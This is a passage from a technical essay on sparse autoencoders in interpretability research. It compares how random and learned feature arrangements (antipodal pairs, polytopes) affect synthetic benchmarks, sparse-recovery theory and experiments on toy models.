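| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| Above 0.5, below 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 50, all negative | 0 |

The learned dictionary's histogram has only two kinds of pairs, perpendicular and opposite, while the random dictionary's is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. The summary statistics differ less consistently.

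| | Antipodal pairs | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap | 100 | 198 |
| Sum of overlaps with their signs | −100 | 0 on average |
| Largest positive overlap | 0 | 0.49 |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.51 |
| D_i of a feature | 0.50 | 0.34 on average, mostly 0.28 to 0.41 |
| Sum of D_i, out of 50 | 50 | 34 |
| One-active interference, zero biases | 0 | 99 |
| One-active loss with the best shared bias | 0 | about 12 |

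With zero biases, the toy model does little better using the random dictionary than it would by outputting zero for every feature. Its loss is 99, compared with 100 for all-zero outputs and 50 for a model that stores 50 features perfectly and drops the rest. The loss is high because each active feature produces small false readings in about half of the other 99 outputs, and the squares of these readings add up to nearly as much as the loss from missing the feature.

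A bias removes most of this error because the individual readings are small. If every output has a bias of −0.17, only the 12% or so of overlaps above 0.17 can cause interference, and the one-active loss falls to about 12. Almost two thirds of the remaining loss is error on the active feature, because the bias reduces its readout too. Lengthening the directions slightly, as in the pentagon, lowers the total to about 7. Random directions can therefore encode very sparse features fairly well, and the zero-bias figure exaggerates their disadvantage. The antipodal pairs still have a lower loss, even without a bias.

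The gap widens again when features are active more often. Because the random dictionary has no blocks, the one-active loss describes it only when p is well below 0.01. At p = 0.05, five features are active on average. In the random dictionary, the other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 to every feature's readout before the bias and ReLU. In the learned dictionary, an active feature's readout is exact unless its partner is also active, which happens 5% of the time.

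## What synthetic dictionary tests plant and what they have found

At least one published test uses a dictionary just like the random example above. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that plants 100 random unit vectors in 50 dimensions and switches on exactly five at a time. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes 16 test configurations with more features per dimension and "approximately incoherent" dictionaries, in which all overlaps are fairly small. The tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and by Korznikov and colleagues have even more features per dimension.

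| Test | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Squared overlap of random directions, relative to the least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 2 | 2.0 |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | 100 | 50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | 3,072 to 12,288 | 768 | 4 to 16 | 1.33 to 1.07 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 1.05 |
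| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 1.03 |

Random directions are the most doubtful choice in the two smallest tests, because at two features per dimension a toy model can store every feature in antipodal pairs. At 21 or 32 features per dimension, none of the small polytopes would fit, so a toy model would have to drop most of the features or spread their overlaps widely, as in Bal's diffuse regime. Random directions match that regime more closely.

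### How SynthSAEBench picks its directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a standard test for other researchers to reuse. Each of its 16,384 directions starts as 768 independent draws from a normal distribution, rescaled to length 1. This is equivalent to drawing it uniformly from the sphere. One hundred steps of gradient descent then lower the loss

L = Σ_{i≠j} (d_i·d_j)² + λ Σ_i (|d_i| − 1)²

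where d_i is the i-th planted direction. The first sum is the total squared overlap, and the second keeps the lengths close to 1. A final rescaling makes every length exactly 1.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how crowded the dictionary is by averaging each feature's largest unsigned overlap with any other feature. The average is about 0.15, and their formula for purely random directions gives 0.149, so the adjustment makes no visible difference. The total squared overlap starts within 5% of the minimum, so even a perfect optimiser would shrink the typical overlap by only about 2%.

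The loss also does not favour the learned shapes. Every tight frame of unit-length directions has the same, minimal total squared overlap, and the loss depends only on that total once the lengths are 1. If 8,192 directions form a tight frame in the 768 dimensions, adding the exact opposite of each one gives a tight frame of 16,384 directions, with every feature in an antipodal pair. Adding an exact copy of each one also gives a tight frame, although no method could then tell a feature from its copy. Both dictionaries have the same loss as a tight frame of the same size with no large overlaps. Gradient descent from a random start evens out how strongly the dictionary covers each direction of the space, then stops at a nearby tight frame.

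Feature directions can be placed so that their largest overlaps are much smaller than those of random directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that ideally placed directions would have practically the same average largest overlap as random ones, so that their analysis applies either way. Kerdock codes, a construction from coding theory, give 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions in 256 dimensions, and any two directions from different sets have an overlap of exactly 0.0625 in size. Three such arrangements in mutually perpendicular subspaces fit into 768 dimensions and can hold all 16,384 features with no larger overlap. Minimising the benchmark's loss does not produce such arrangements because the loss penalises the sum of the squared overlaps, not the largest ones.

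The same argument affects how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the level of crowding. They estimate that a billion features would produce a level of about 0.15 in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. That estimate uses the formula for random directions, so it assumes that the language model's features are arranged at random. They acknowledge the wider gap in their list of limitations, writing that they "do not attempt to model complex feature geometry aside from superposition noise". They add that nobody knows the right number of features or level of superposition for a real model.

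### What SAEs recover from it

The synthetic data is meant to be realistic in how often features are active and which are active together. Activation probabilities follow Zipf's law, a power law common in language, and range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. On average, 34 features are active per input. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent is active at a time. The activations of different features also have weak random correlations. None of this affects the feature directions, so features that are often active together are no closer or further apart than any others.

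The recommended SAE has only 4,096 atoms, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer atoms than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs:

- The standard SAE has a penalty on the sum of its activations.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom.
- Matryoshka also trains smaller portions of its dictionary to reconstruct the input alone.
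- Matching pursuit picks its atoms one after another.

The table shows their results with an average of 25 active atoms. F1 scores each atom as a detector for the feature it matches best, combining how often the feature is present when the atom is active with how often the atom is active when the feature is present. Direction recovery is the average unsigned cosine between atoms and features when each atom is paired with a different feature.

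| SAE | F1 | Direction recovery | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction has the worst F1. The best F1 in the table is 0.88, well below the 0.974 that logistic regression probes trained with the true labels reached on the 4,096 most frequent features.

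The random overlaps between feature directions probably explain little of the gap between SAEs and probes. Each probe detects nearly every occurrence of its feature from a single projection of the activation vector. The activation vectors have an average length of 28, so by a rough calculation the other features add noise of about 28/√768, or 1, to a readout, while an active feature typically has a strength of 4 to 5. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because each probe's threshold is tuned for the best F1, whereas an SAE atom counts as active whenever its value is above zero. The rest more likely arises because the SAE has to learn without labels, has only a quarter as many atoms as there are features, and has to handle features that imply one another.

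Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, activation probabilities, strengths and depth of the trees. Matryoshka generally still did better on feature quality, and matching pursuit on reconstruction. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to changes in activity, but all of the experiments used the same kind of dictionary.

### Matching pursuit and overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did change the overlaps in one experiment, keeping the 16,384 features and varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. For random directions, increasing the dimensions over this range lowers the average largest overlap from about 0.26 to 0.11. As overlap increased, most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit explained more, but its F1 and direction recovery fell.

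The way matching pursuit works suggests why. It finds the atom with the largest projection onto the activation vector, subtracts that projection, and repeats the search on the remainder. If directions overlap, each subtraction also removes a little of the other active features, so the remainder matches no single feature. Some atom will usually fit it by chance. For an arbitrary remainder, the best of 4,096 random atoms removes about 5% of the squared length in 256 dimensions but less than 1% in 1,536. The SAE can therefore improve its reconstruction by using atoms for features that are absent.

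This result could well depend on the overlaps being random. With perpendicular antipodal pairs, subtracting one feature would affect only its partner, leaving much less remainder to fit. But this experiment had between 11 and 64 features per dimension, far too many for antipodal pairs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which presents the matching-pursuit SAE, points out that its dictionary can contain closely aligned atoms as long as they are not active on the same input. Changing the number of dimensions makes random overlaps larger or smaller but does not test closely aligned atoms of this kind, or any other pattern of overlap.

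Choosing atoms in several steps does not necessarily hurt direction recovery. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with BeFOND, which starts with a guess about which features are present and revises it several times. An atom that already accounts for part of the input suppresses other atoms whose directions overlap positively with its own. BeFOND recovered directions best at every level of overlap, and its lead over ordinary SAEs grew as overlap increased.

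When they removed the interactions between atoms, recovery got worse as overlap increased. Restoring only the suppressive interactions, which come from positive overlaps, reversed much of the decline. Restoring only the excitatory ones, which come from negative overlaps, activated nearly the whole dictionary without a comparable gain. These results bear on the choice of directions because about half the overlaps in a random dictionary are positive, while a dictionary of perpendicular antipodal pairs has none. BeFOND's advantage from suppression should disappear with such pairs.

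The other finding is a theorem about encoders that compute each atom's activation from a single projection, as most SAEs do. Assuming on/off features and normally distributed noise, Vafaii and colleagues prove that if a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no function of one projection can give the exact probability that the feature is present. Practically every random dictionary meets this condition for every feature, and so does a pentagon. Antipodal pairs that are perpendicular to one another do not, because the projection onto a pair's line contains all the activation vector's information about its two features. Tests with random directions therefore put ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage that they would not face with these pairs, one of the most common learned arrangements. The probes' F1 of 0.974 suggests that the disadvantage is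 small at SynthSAEBench's usual level of overlap.

### A harder test with 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues did not adjust their random directions. Their dictionary is more crowded than SynthSAEBench's, with a feature's largest unsigned overlap averaging about 0.37. Features activate independently, and the SAEs have the correct average number of active atoms. The four SAE designs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK, which keeps exactly the k largest activations on each input.

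All activation probabilities are equal in the simpler setting. In another, they range from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, with the same average of 20 active features.

| | Same probability for all features | Widely varying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | about 0.67 for the three other than TopK | about 0.71 |
| Features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Features recovered by the other three | almost none | 7 to 9% |

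In the simpler setting, BatchTopK matched, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only three of the 3,200 directions. In the other setting, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found the true features.

TopK's success in the simpler setting shows that the random directions can be found from the activation vectors. The other three designs failed on the same kind of data, so the arrangement alone does not explain their failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its strict limit on active atoms, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the setting with varying probabilities, the shortage of examples of rare features is another obvious cause of failure.

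The crowding still makes the task very hard. The other active features add noise to each readout, and this noise is roughly half as large as a typical active feature's value. If an encoder projected the activation vector onto the true directions, roughly 50 or more absent features would have higher readouts than a typical active one, although only 20 are active. A better arrangement could change which features interfere with one another, but it could not reduce the interference much on average, because random directions are already very close to the minimum squared overlap.

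A toy model might not store all these features. *Emergent phases of superposition* estimates the critical width as E log(n/E), which is about 101 for n = 3,200 equally frequent features with E = 20 active. That is so close to the 100 dimensions available that the estimate is too rough to show whether a toy model would keep every feature or drop many of them. For SynthSAEBench, the estimate is about 210, well below the 768 dimensions available, though unequal frequencies raise the requirement.

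Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since three of the four designs fail even with independent features. Correlated activity would plausibly make it harder, but more realistic directions might not, because a real network might arrange its features in a way that makes them easier to recover. Korznikov and colleagues also call TopK's success on synthetic data an artefact of the simplified setup. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with largely random, frozen components scored close to fully trained ones, as was the case for the other designs.

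### How far the benchmark has spread

Several studies in 2026 used SynthSAEBench's dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues used it to compare BeFOND with other methods, including a version with as many atoms as features. Korznikov and colleagues checked their four designs on it and found the same pattern as in their own test. TopK recovered the features best, while the others had low recovery despite explaining 77 to 89% of the variance.

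However, Matryoshka came last in that check and first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. The two teams used the same planted directions but different training settings and scores. One score averages over every true feature, and the other only over matched pairs. A design can therefore go from best to worst without any change in the arrangement, so it is hard to attribute any single bad result to the directions.

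*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses synthetic data to check common scores for evaluating SAEs on real language models. It applies the scores to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true quality of each SAE is known. One score, spurious correlation removal, measures how well deleting a few atoms removes an unwanted association from a classifier. On this score, a perfect dictionary of 4,096 true directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Partly for this reason, the paper recommends that researchers stop using the score.

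The check also shows that whether a score appears to track true recovery can depend on the details of the synthetic model. Across variants of SynthSAEBench, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and true direction recovery ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Someone who tested only the most favourable variant would have endorsed the score. Shi and colleagues note more generally that a synthetic test establishes recovery only for its own generator, and that applying the result to a trained network requires knowing how that network represents its features.

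### Tests with other arrangements

A few tests plant directions that are not drawn independently at random. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, each a mixture of its own independent direction and one that all features share. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets the expected overlap between features. With 16 features active per input, all the SAEs tested performed well at ρ = 0. At ρ = 0.9, standard SAEs became unstable, and at typical sparsity levels over 95% of a dictionary could go unused. A modified SAE reduced the unused share to about 41%.

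The arrangement of feature directions can therefore determine whether an SAE works at all, even when the number of features, dimensions and active features stays the same. But this dictionary differs from a random one in the opposite way from a toy model's. At ρ = 0.9, all the directions cluster around the shared one, and nearly every overlap is large and positive. The toy model's loss penalises these overlaps, so a toy model trained on independent features would not learn such a dictionary. The failure at ρ = 0.9 thus gives no reason to expect SAEs to fail on antipodal pairs or pentagons.

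*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) describes a small test with ten wave patterns that can appear at different positions in a signal. The largest overlap is 0.31 between different patterns but 0.98 between shifted copies of the same one. The average cosine between true and learned patterns was 0.82 to 0.94 when few patterns were active in the same stretch of signal, and fell to 0.56 when about five were. For the same number of active patterns, adding copies of one pattern reduced recovery more than adding different patterns. As with the shared direction, the experimenter designed the large overlaps; they did not come from a network that learned to limit interference.

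Some small tests use perpendicular feature directions, a practice that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* traces to the 2022 toy models. These tests can isolate the effects of correlated or hierarchical feature activity, but they cannot include superposition.

None of these generators plants antipodal pairs, pentagons or the columns of a trained toy model's W. The test in *Beyond a Bag of Features* comes closer by planting directions from an SAE trained on a language model, but those directions are the output of a dictionary method. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal trained SAEs directly on the activations of toy models. There, an atom could match one feature of an antipodal pair perfectly and still be useless for detecting it.

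## Which feature combinations can be recovered from each arrangement

An SAE receives only the activation vector h = Wx. If two combinations of feature values produce the same h, no decoder can tell them apart, even given every feature direction and unlimited computing time. The feature directions alone therefore determine part of how hard it is to recover feature values from an arrangement.

Two different combinations x and x' produce the same h exactly when W(x − x') = 0, meaning that the feature directions, weighted by the entries of x − x', sum to zero. Such weighted sums always exist when n exceeds m. The arrangements differ in the smallest number of directions needed to form one and in the signs of the weights.

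### Cancellation in the learned shapes

The two features in an antipodal pair share one line, and the position along it gives only the difference x_1 − x_2. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel, and the result is the same as if both were absent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with unequal strengths, in which a simple ReLU readout turns values of 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.2 and 0. Values of 0.5 and 0.3 would give the same result.

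A decoder can't solve this problem even if it knows the probabilities. If the two features are independent, with activation probability p and uniform values, the chance that both were active is at most p, whatever difference the decoder observes. For sparse features, the best guess is therefore always that only one was active.

The three directions of a triangle add up to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount leaves h unchanged. Shi and colleagues point out that three equally active features are therefore indistinguishable from an empty input. Cui and colleagues give another example, with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from each gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same h.

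The simple readout loses more than that. It returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so the second feature disappears as well. A better decoder would take the three readouts before the ReLU (0.3, 0 and −0.3), subtract the lowest from each, and multiply by 2/3, which gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0. This rule recovers the feature values exactly whenever at most two features of the triangle are active. The same approach works for up to three active features in a tetrahedron.

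In a pentagon, two active features can be confused with one. If two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.62 along the direction of the feature between them. This is the same activation vector as when only that feature is active, with a value of 0.62.

### Spark and signed codes

Mathematicians studied this problem as sparse representation long before SAEs. They call the vector x a code and ask when the sparsest code that produces h is unique. Donoho and Elad (2003) answered this in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* using the spark, the smallest number of columns of W that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero.

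If a code has fewer than spark/2 non-zero entries, no other code that sparse produces the same h. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a two-line proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. If two different codes x and y produce the same h, then W(x − y) = 0, so x − y has at least spark non-zero entries. It can't have more than x and y have together, so if x has fewer than spark/2, y must have more than spark/2.

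An antipodal pair has a spark of 2, so the theorem covers only the code with no active features. If values can be negative, recovery can fail even with one active feature, because feature 1 at +1 and feature 2 at −1 produce the same h. Random directions have the highest possible spark, m + 1, because any m of them are linearly independent with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, no two different codes with at most 384 active features each produce the same h.

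Coherence, the largest absolute overlap between any two feature directions, gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to check. A code is guaranteed to be unique if it has fewer than (1 + 1/coherence)/2 active features. I estimate that 1,536 random directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.18, so the guarantee covers only codes with up to three active features.

 The spark guarantees uniqueness for over a hundred times as many, although finding the unique code may require an impractically long search.

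### Neighbourliness and non-negative codes

The toy model's features and an SAE's activations are never negative, which rules out some of these collisions. Non-negativity also allows a practical decoder that uses linear programming to find the non-negative code with the smallest sum of entries among those that produce h.

Whether this decoder succeeds depends on the polytope spanned by the feature directions and the origin. The polytope is outwardly k-neighbourly if every set of k feature directions forms the corners of one of its faces. This condition holds exactly when linear programming recovers every non-negative code with up to k active features. When the code is scaled so that its entries add up to 1, h is a weighted average of the active directions. If those directions form a face, no other weighted average of the polytope's corners equals h, so any other code for h has a larger sum.

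The two features in an antipodal pair cannot be recovered when both are active (k = 2). Each is a corner of the polytope, but the line between them runs through the origin rather than along a face. In a pentagon, neighbouring features can be recovered together because an edge joins them, but non-neighbours cannot because the line between them cuts through the interior.

| Arrangement | Spark | Active features, signed codes always unique | Active features, non-negative codes always recovered |
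|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pairs | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangles | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tetrahedra | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pentagons | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,536 random directions in 768 dimensions | 769 | 384 | about 102 |

The last entry comes from *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006), which calculates how many active features linear programming can recover when the directions are random. The thresholds apply to large dictionaries and depend on the ratio m/n. At a ratio of 1/2, they give the following limits for 768 dimensions.

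| | Every code | Most codes |
|---|---|---|
| Signed values | 68 | 295 |
| Non-negative values | 102 | 428 |

The limits for most codes are far higher because they allow a small fraction of combinations to fail. Donoho and Tanner checked these limits in simulations with only 200 features, and recovery changed from success to failure close to the predicted point.

### An example with 20 active features

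Suppose that 1,536 independent features share 768 dimensions and that 20 are active on average. The activation probability is 20/1,536, or 1.3%. If the features form 768 perpendicular antipodal pairs, both members of a given pair are active with probability 0.00017. The chance that this happens to at least one pair is

1 − (1 − 0.00017)^768 ≈ 0.12

On about 12% of inputs, no decoder can recover all the feature values. Each individual feature is affected much less often, because when it is active, its partner is also active only 1.3% of the time. When both are active, the other features on that input are unaffected.

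With random directions, 20 active features are far below the limit of 102, so linear programming should recover practically every input exactly. The gap between random directions and antipodal pairs grows as more features become active. Half of all inputs to the antipodal arrangement contain a cancelling pair once about 46 features are active on average, while most inputs remain recoverable with random directions up to about 428.

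Recovery from antipodal pairs fails when both features in a pair are active, regardless of how many features are active in total. A decoder can recover 768 active features if there is one from each pair. The 12% figure would therefore change considerably if features tended to occur together or to exclude each other.

Triangles fail less often with a good decoder. 768 dimensions hold 384 triangles, and at the same activation probability, fewer than 0.1% of inputs activate all three features of at least one triangle. But about 18% of inputs activate two or more features of at least one triangle, and the simple readout gets all of those inputs wrong.

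### When the encoder is simple

Linear programming solves for all the feature activations together. Most SAEs instead compute each activation from one dot product, a bias and a ReLU. With antipodal pairs, this simpler method recovers as much as linear programming, because both methods return only the difference between the two activations when both features in a pair are active.

With random directions, each active feature produces false positive readings in about half of the other outputs. Linear programming can identify which features explain these readings, but a single dot product can't. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that two or more features can be active and that W satisfies the restricted isometry property, so it roughly preserves the length of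 every sparse code. An ideal decoder can then recover the codes, but an encoder with one linear step followed by a nonlinearity can't recover all of them.

They argue that the encoder's readouts before the nonlinearity are a linear function of h and so vary in at most m dimensions, too few to reproduce every sparse code of n features. The triangle illustrates the problem, since its better decoder had to compare three readouts to find the lowest. The theorem does not cover antipodal pairs because W maps two equally active partners to zero, which does not preserve the length of their code.

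Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, compare two methods for finding the active features when feature directions are random. The simpler method picks the k features whose directions have the largest dot products with h. It reliably finds the active features if m exceeds about 8k log(n − k), assuming that they are equally strong and there is almost no noise. The lasso, an optimisation method related to linear programming, needs about 2k log(n − k) + k + 1 dimensions. With 20 of 1,536 features active, these formulas give 1,172 and 314 dimensions. The example's 768 dimensions are enough for the lasso but too few to guarantee that the simpler method works, although it still may.

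The table gives a rough calculation of how much the simple encoder loses in the example, measured as the average squared error per input, summed over all features, for values uniform between 0 and 1. Outputting zero for every feature would give an error of 6.7.

| Decoder with known directions | Antipodal pairs | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 0.04 | practically 0 |
| Dot product with the feature's own direction, best bias, ReLU | 0.04 | about 0.8 |
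| Best dot product, scale and bias, ReLU | 0.04 | about 0.3 |

Random directions are thus easier for the ideal decoder but harder for the simple one. The encoder in the last row does better because each of its vectors is tilted away from the other features' directions, which halves the average squared interference.

The order can reverse if the encoder only has to detect which features are present. If active features always have the value 1, antipodal pairs still fail on 12% of inputs, because active partners cancel. With random directions, taking dot products with the features' own directions gives at least one mistake on roughly a quarter of inputs, but using the tilted encoder vectors reduces this to about 1%. Small readout errors matter less here because there are no weak activations to confuse with interference. Even a simple encoder could therefore score higher with random directions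 on a test of detection, although antipodal pairs score higher when the test measures the accuracy of the values.

The ReLU matters in both cases. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a purely linear decoder needs more dimensions than a non-linear one. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the number of dimensions needed grows almost with the square of the number of active features for a linear decoder, but roughly in proportion to the number of active features for linear programming.

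### Known and unknown directions

Spark, neighbourliness and the thresholds for random directions all apply when the decoder is given W. They limit how accurately an SAE's activations can match the feature values, but they don't determine whether training will find the directions. O'Neill and colleagues separated these two problems in experiments with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features per input. They trained the encoder on the correct codes in one setting, gave it the correct dictionary in another, and gave it neither in the third. More elaborate encoders inferred the codes considerably better than the SAE's encoder, with little extra computation.

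An SAE can learn the feature directions even when the feature values can't be recovered from most individual inputs. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, an average of 20 features were active per input. The threshold theory puts the limit for recovering most non-negative codes at about 16, so linear programming would fail on most inputs even with the true directions. The TopK SAE still found nearly all of those directions. Training combines evidence from many inputs, so errors on individual inputs can average out. The matching criterion was also loose, since a learned direction needed a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with a true one.

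Cancellation in antipodal pairs also interferes more with recovering feature values than with finding feature directions. In the example, a feature's partner is absent on 98.7% of the inputs where the feature is active. When both are active, their sum still lies on the same line, so it does not introduce a wrong direction. However, methods that allow negative activations cannot distinguish two opposite features from one feature that takes both signs. An SAE avoids this ambiguity by requiring non-negative activations.

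*Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary* (2013) notes that recovering a code requires small sets of directions to be linearly independent, while recovering the vector itself may not. An SAE's reconstruction error measures only how well the vector is recovered. If two features with opposite directions have values 1.0 and 0.8, an SAE that reports 0.2 and 0 reconstructs h perfectly but gets both values wrong.

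Cui and colleagues consider an SAE with no biases or sparsity penalty, as many atoms as features, and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They state that if no two feature directions overlap positively, the true directions become the unique best solution as the features become extremely sparse. This fits the fact that cancellation requires at least two active features.

However, uniqueness fails for antipodal pairs. For example, two perpendicular pairs can lie along the axes of a plane while an SAE's four atoms point in the same directions rotated by 45 degrees. When a feature on the positive horizontal axis has the value 1, the two nearest atoms reconstruct h exactly with activations of 0.71 each. The atoms can also reconstruct every other vector in the plane exactly, so they have zero reconstruction error at any sparsity even though none of them matches a feature.

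In higher dimensions, m perpendicular antipodal pairs of atoms can reconstruct any activation vector, so an SAE with at least 2m atoms has the same problem with random directions. Only the sparsity rule can favour the true dictionary. In the plane, the true atoms represent the single feature with one activation of 1, while the rotated ones need two activations totalling 1.41. Penalising the sum would favour the true atoms, and allowing only one active atom would prevent the rotated ones from reconstructing the input.

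## Dictionary learning on directions taken from trained toy models

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal tested whether a sparsity rule picks out the true atoms when the directions come from a trained network. Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the hidden vectors of the toy model that stores 22 of its 32 features in 8 dimensions. The columns of the trained W serve as the true directions, and six of them form three antipodal pairs.

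### Recovering 22 learned directions

A stored feature counts as recovered if some atom has an unsigned cosine of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. Bal compared SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations with TopK SAEs. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| SAE | Active atoms per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
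| Penalty of 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| Penalty of 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

For both kinds of SAE, recovery improves as reconstruction error rises. With 13 active atoms in an 8-dimensional space, many dictionaries can reconstruct almost any vector, so a low error is little evidence that a dictionary is the true one. A limit of four active atoms is much stricter but still loose, because at most four of the 22 stored features are active on 99.6% of inputs.

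The 11% for k = 13 is no better than chance. In 8 dimensions, a random atom has about a 0.09% chance of landing within 26 degrees of a given feature's line, but the chance that at least one of 128 random atoms does is about 11%. The 15% for the weakest penalty is not clearly above chance either. The 100% for k = 4 is a real success by this score. Bal did not train the same SAEs on 22 random directions in 8 dimensions, so this result does not show whether learned directions are easier or harder to find than random ones.

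The penalty also makes the activations too small. Bal kept the same active atoms for each of 5,000 new vectors and adjusted only their activations to reduce the error. For the SAE with a penalty of 0.1, this removed 91% of the squared error and raised the activations by 22.5% on average. For TopK with k = 4, it removed 65% of the error but left the average activation almost unchanged.

### Atoms that stay silent

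The cosine score compares a feature with the direction an atom adds to the reconstruction. Whether the atom becomes active depends on the encoder, which has separate weights. Bal therefore checked whether each matched atom became active on 500 inputs where only its feature was active. An atom is silent for a feature if it is inactive on all of these inputs.

Features 1 and 8 are one of the antipodal pairs, with a cosine of −0.9998. In the k = 4 SAE, atom 78 is the closest atom to feature 1's direction and, because the pair is antipodal, has a cosine of −0.9997 with feature 8. The matching rule uses the absolute value, 0.9997, which is the highest score of any atom for feature 8, so atom 78 counts as recovering both features.

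Atom 78 is active on every input that contains only feature 1. When only feature 8 is present, the hidden vector points the opposite way, so the encoder's value for the atom is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The atom is therefore inactive for feature 8 despite a nearly perfect match. The same thing happens with features 0 and 5, which share atom 22.

Bal confirmed this by ablation, setting an atom's activation to zero and passing the altered reconstruction through the toy model's readout. On inputs with feature 1, ablating atom 78 lowered that feature's output 535 times as much as it changed the average other output. On inputs with feature 8, ablating the atom changed nothing because its activation was already zero.

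These results come from a re-run with fixed seeds and a single processor thread, which gives the same numbers each time on the same system.

| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered features whose matched atom is silent | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

The abstract reports a much higher figure, with silent atoms for up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar in a degraded SAE. This figure comes from an earlier run with k = 13, in which the matched atom was silent for 17 of the 22 features. But SAEs with this setting recovered only about 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22, so most of the 17 matches must have been below the bar. The only one that Bal identifies as above it is feature 20, with a cosine of 0.92. An atom that barely resembles a feature wouldn't necessarily respond to it, so the 9% and 17% from the re-run are more meaningful.

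In the re-run, the k = 13 SAE recovered 18 of 22 features (82%), compared with an average of 11% over the three earlier seeds. Bal attributes the changed counts to the switch to deterministic training, which led to different weights. Rounding differences are very unlikely to raise recovery that much, so some other setting probably changed too. Rounding can still change the result for features near the threshold. On a Windows build of the same software, the k = 13 counts were 19 recovered and 4 silent because a feature with a cosine of 0.924 fell on the other side of the threshold.

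### Did the SAE miss feature 8?

Bal concludes that the SAE learned one atom for each shared line, and that no improvement in training would remove the silent matches. But a silent match doesn't show that the SAE lacks an atom for feature 8. If Bal is right, antipodal pairs would be a serious problem for SAEs, and tests with random directions would miss it.

An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so atom 78 can only add a vector that points away from feature 8. When feature 8 is active alone, only other atoms can rebuild the hidden vector. If no atom represents a feature with a direction of length 1 and an activation probability of 0.05, the average squared error rises by about 0.05/3 = 0.017. Two such features would add 0.033, three times the total error of 0.011 for k = 4 in the table. That error comes from the earlier runs, but the k = 4 SAE that Bal audited at that time also had two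 silent matches with cosines above 0.9999. So other atoms almost certainly represented most of what those features contributed.

The third nearly antipodal pair, features 2 and 4, supports the same conclusion. The two features share an atom in the k = 13 SAE. In the k = 4 SAE they don't, and neither is matched to a silent atom, so that SAE apparently learned a separate atom for each direction, as one would hope a good SAE does.

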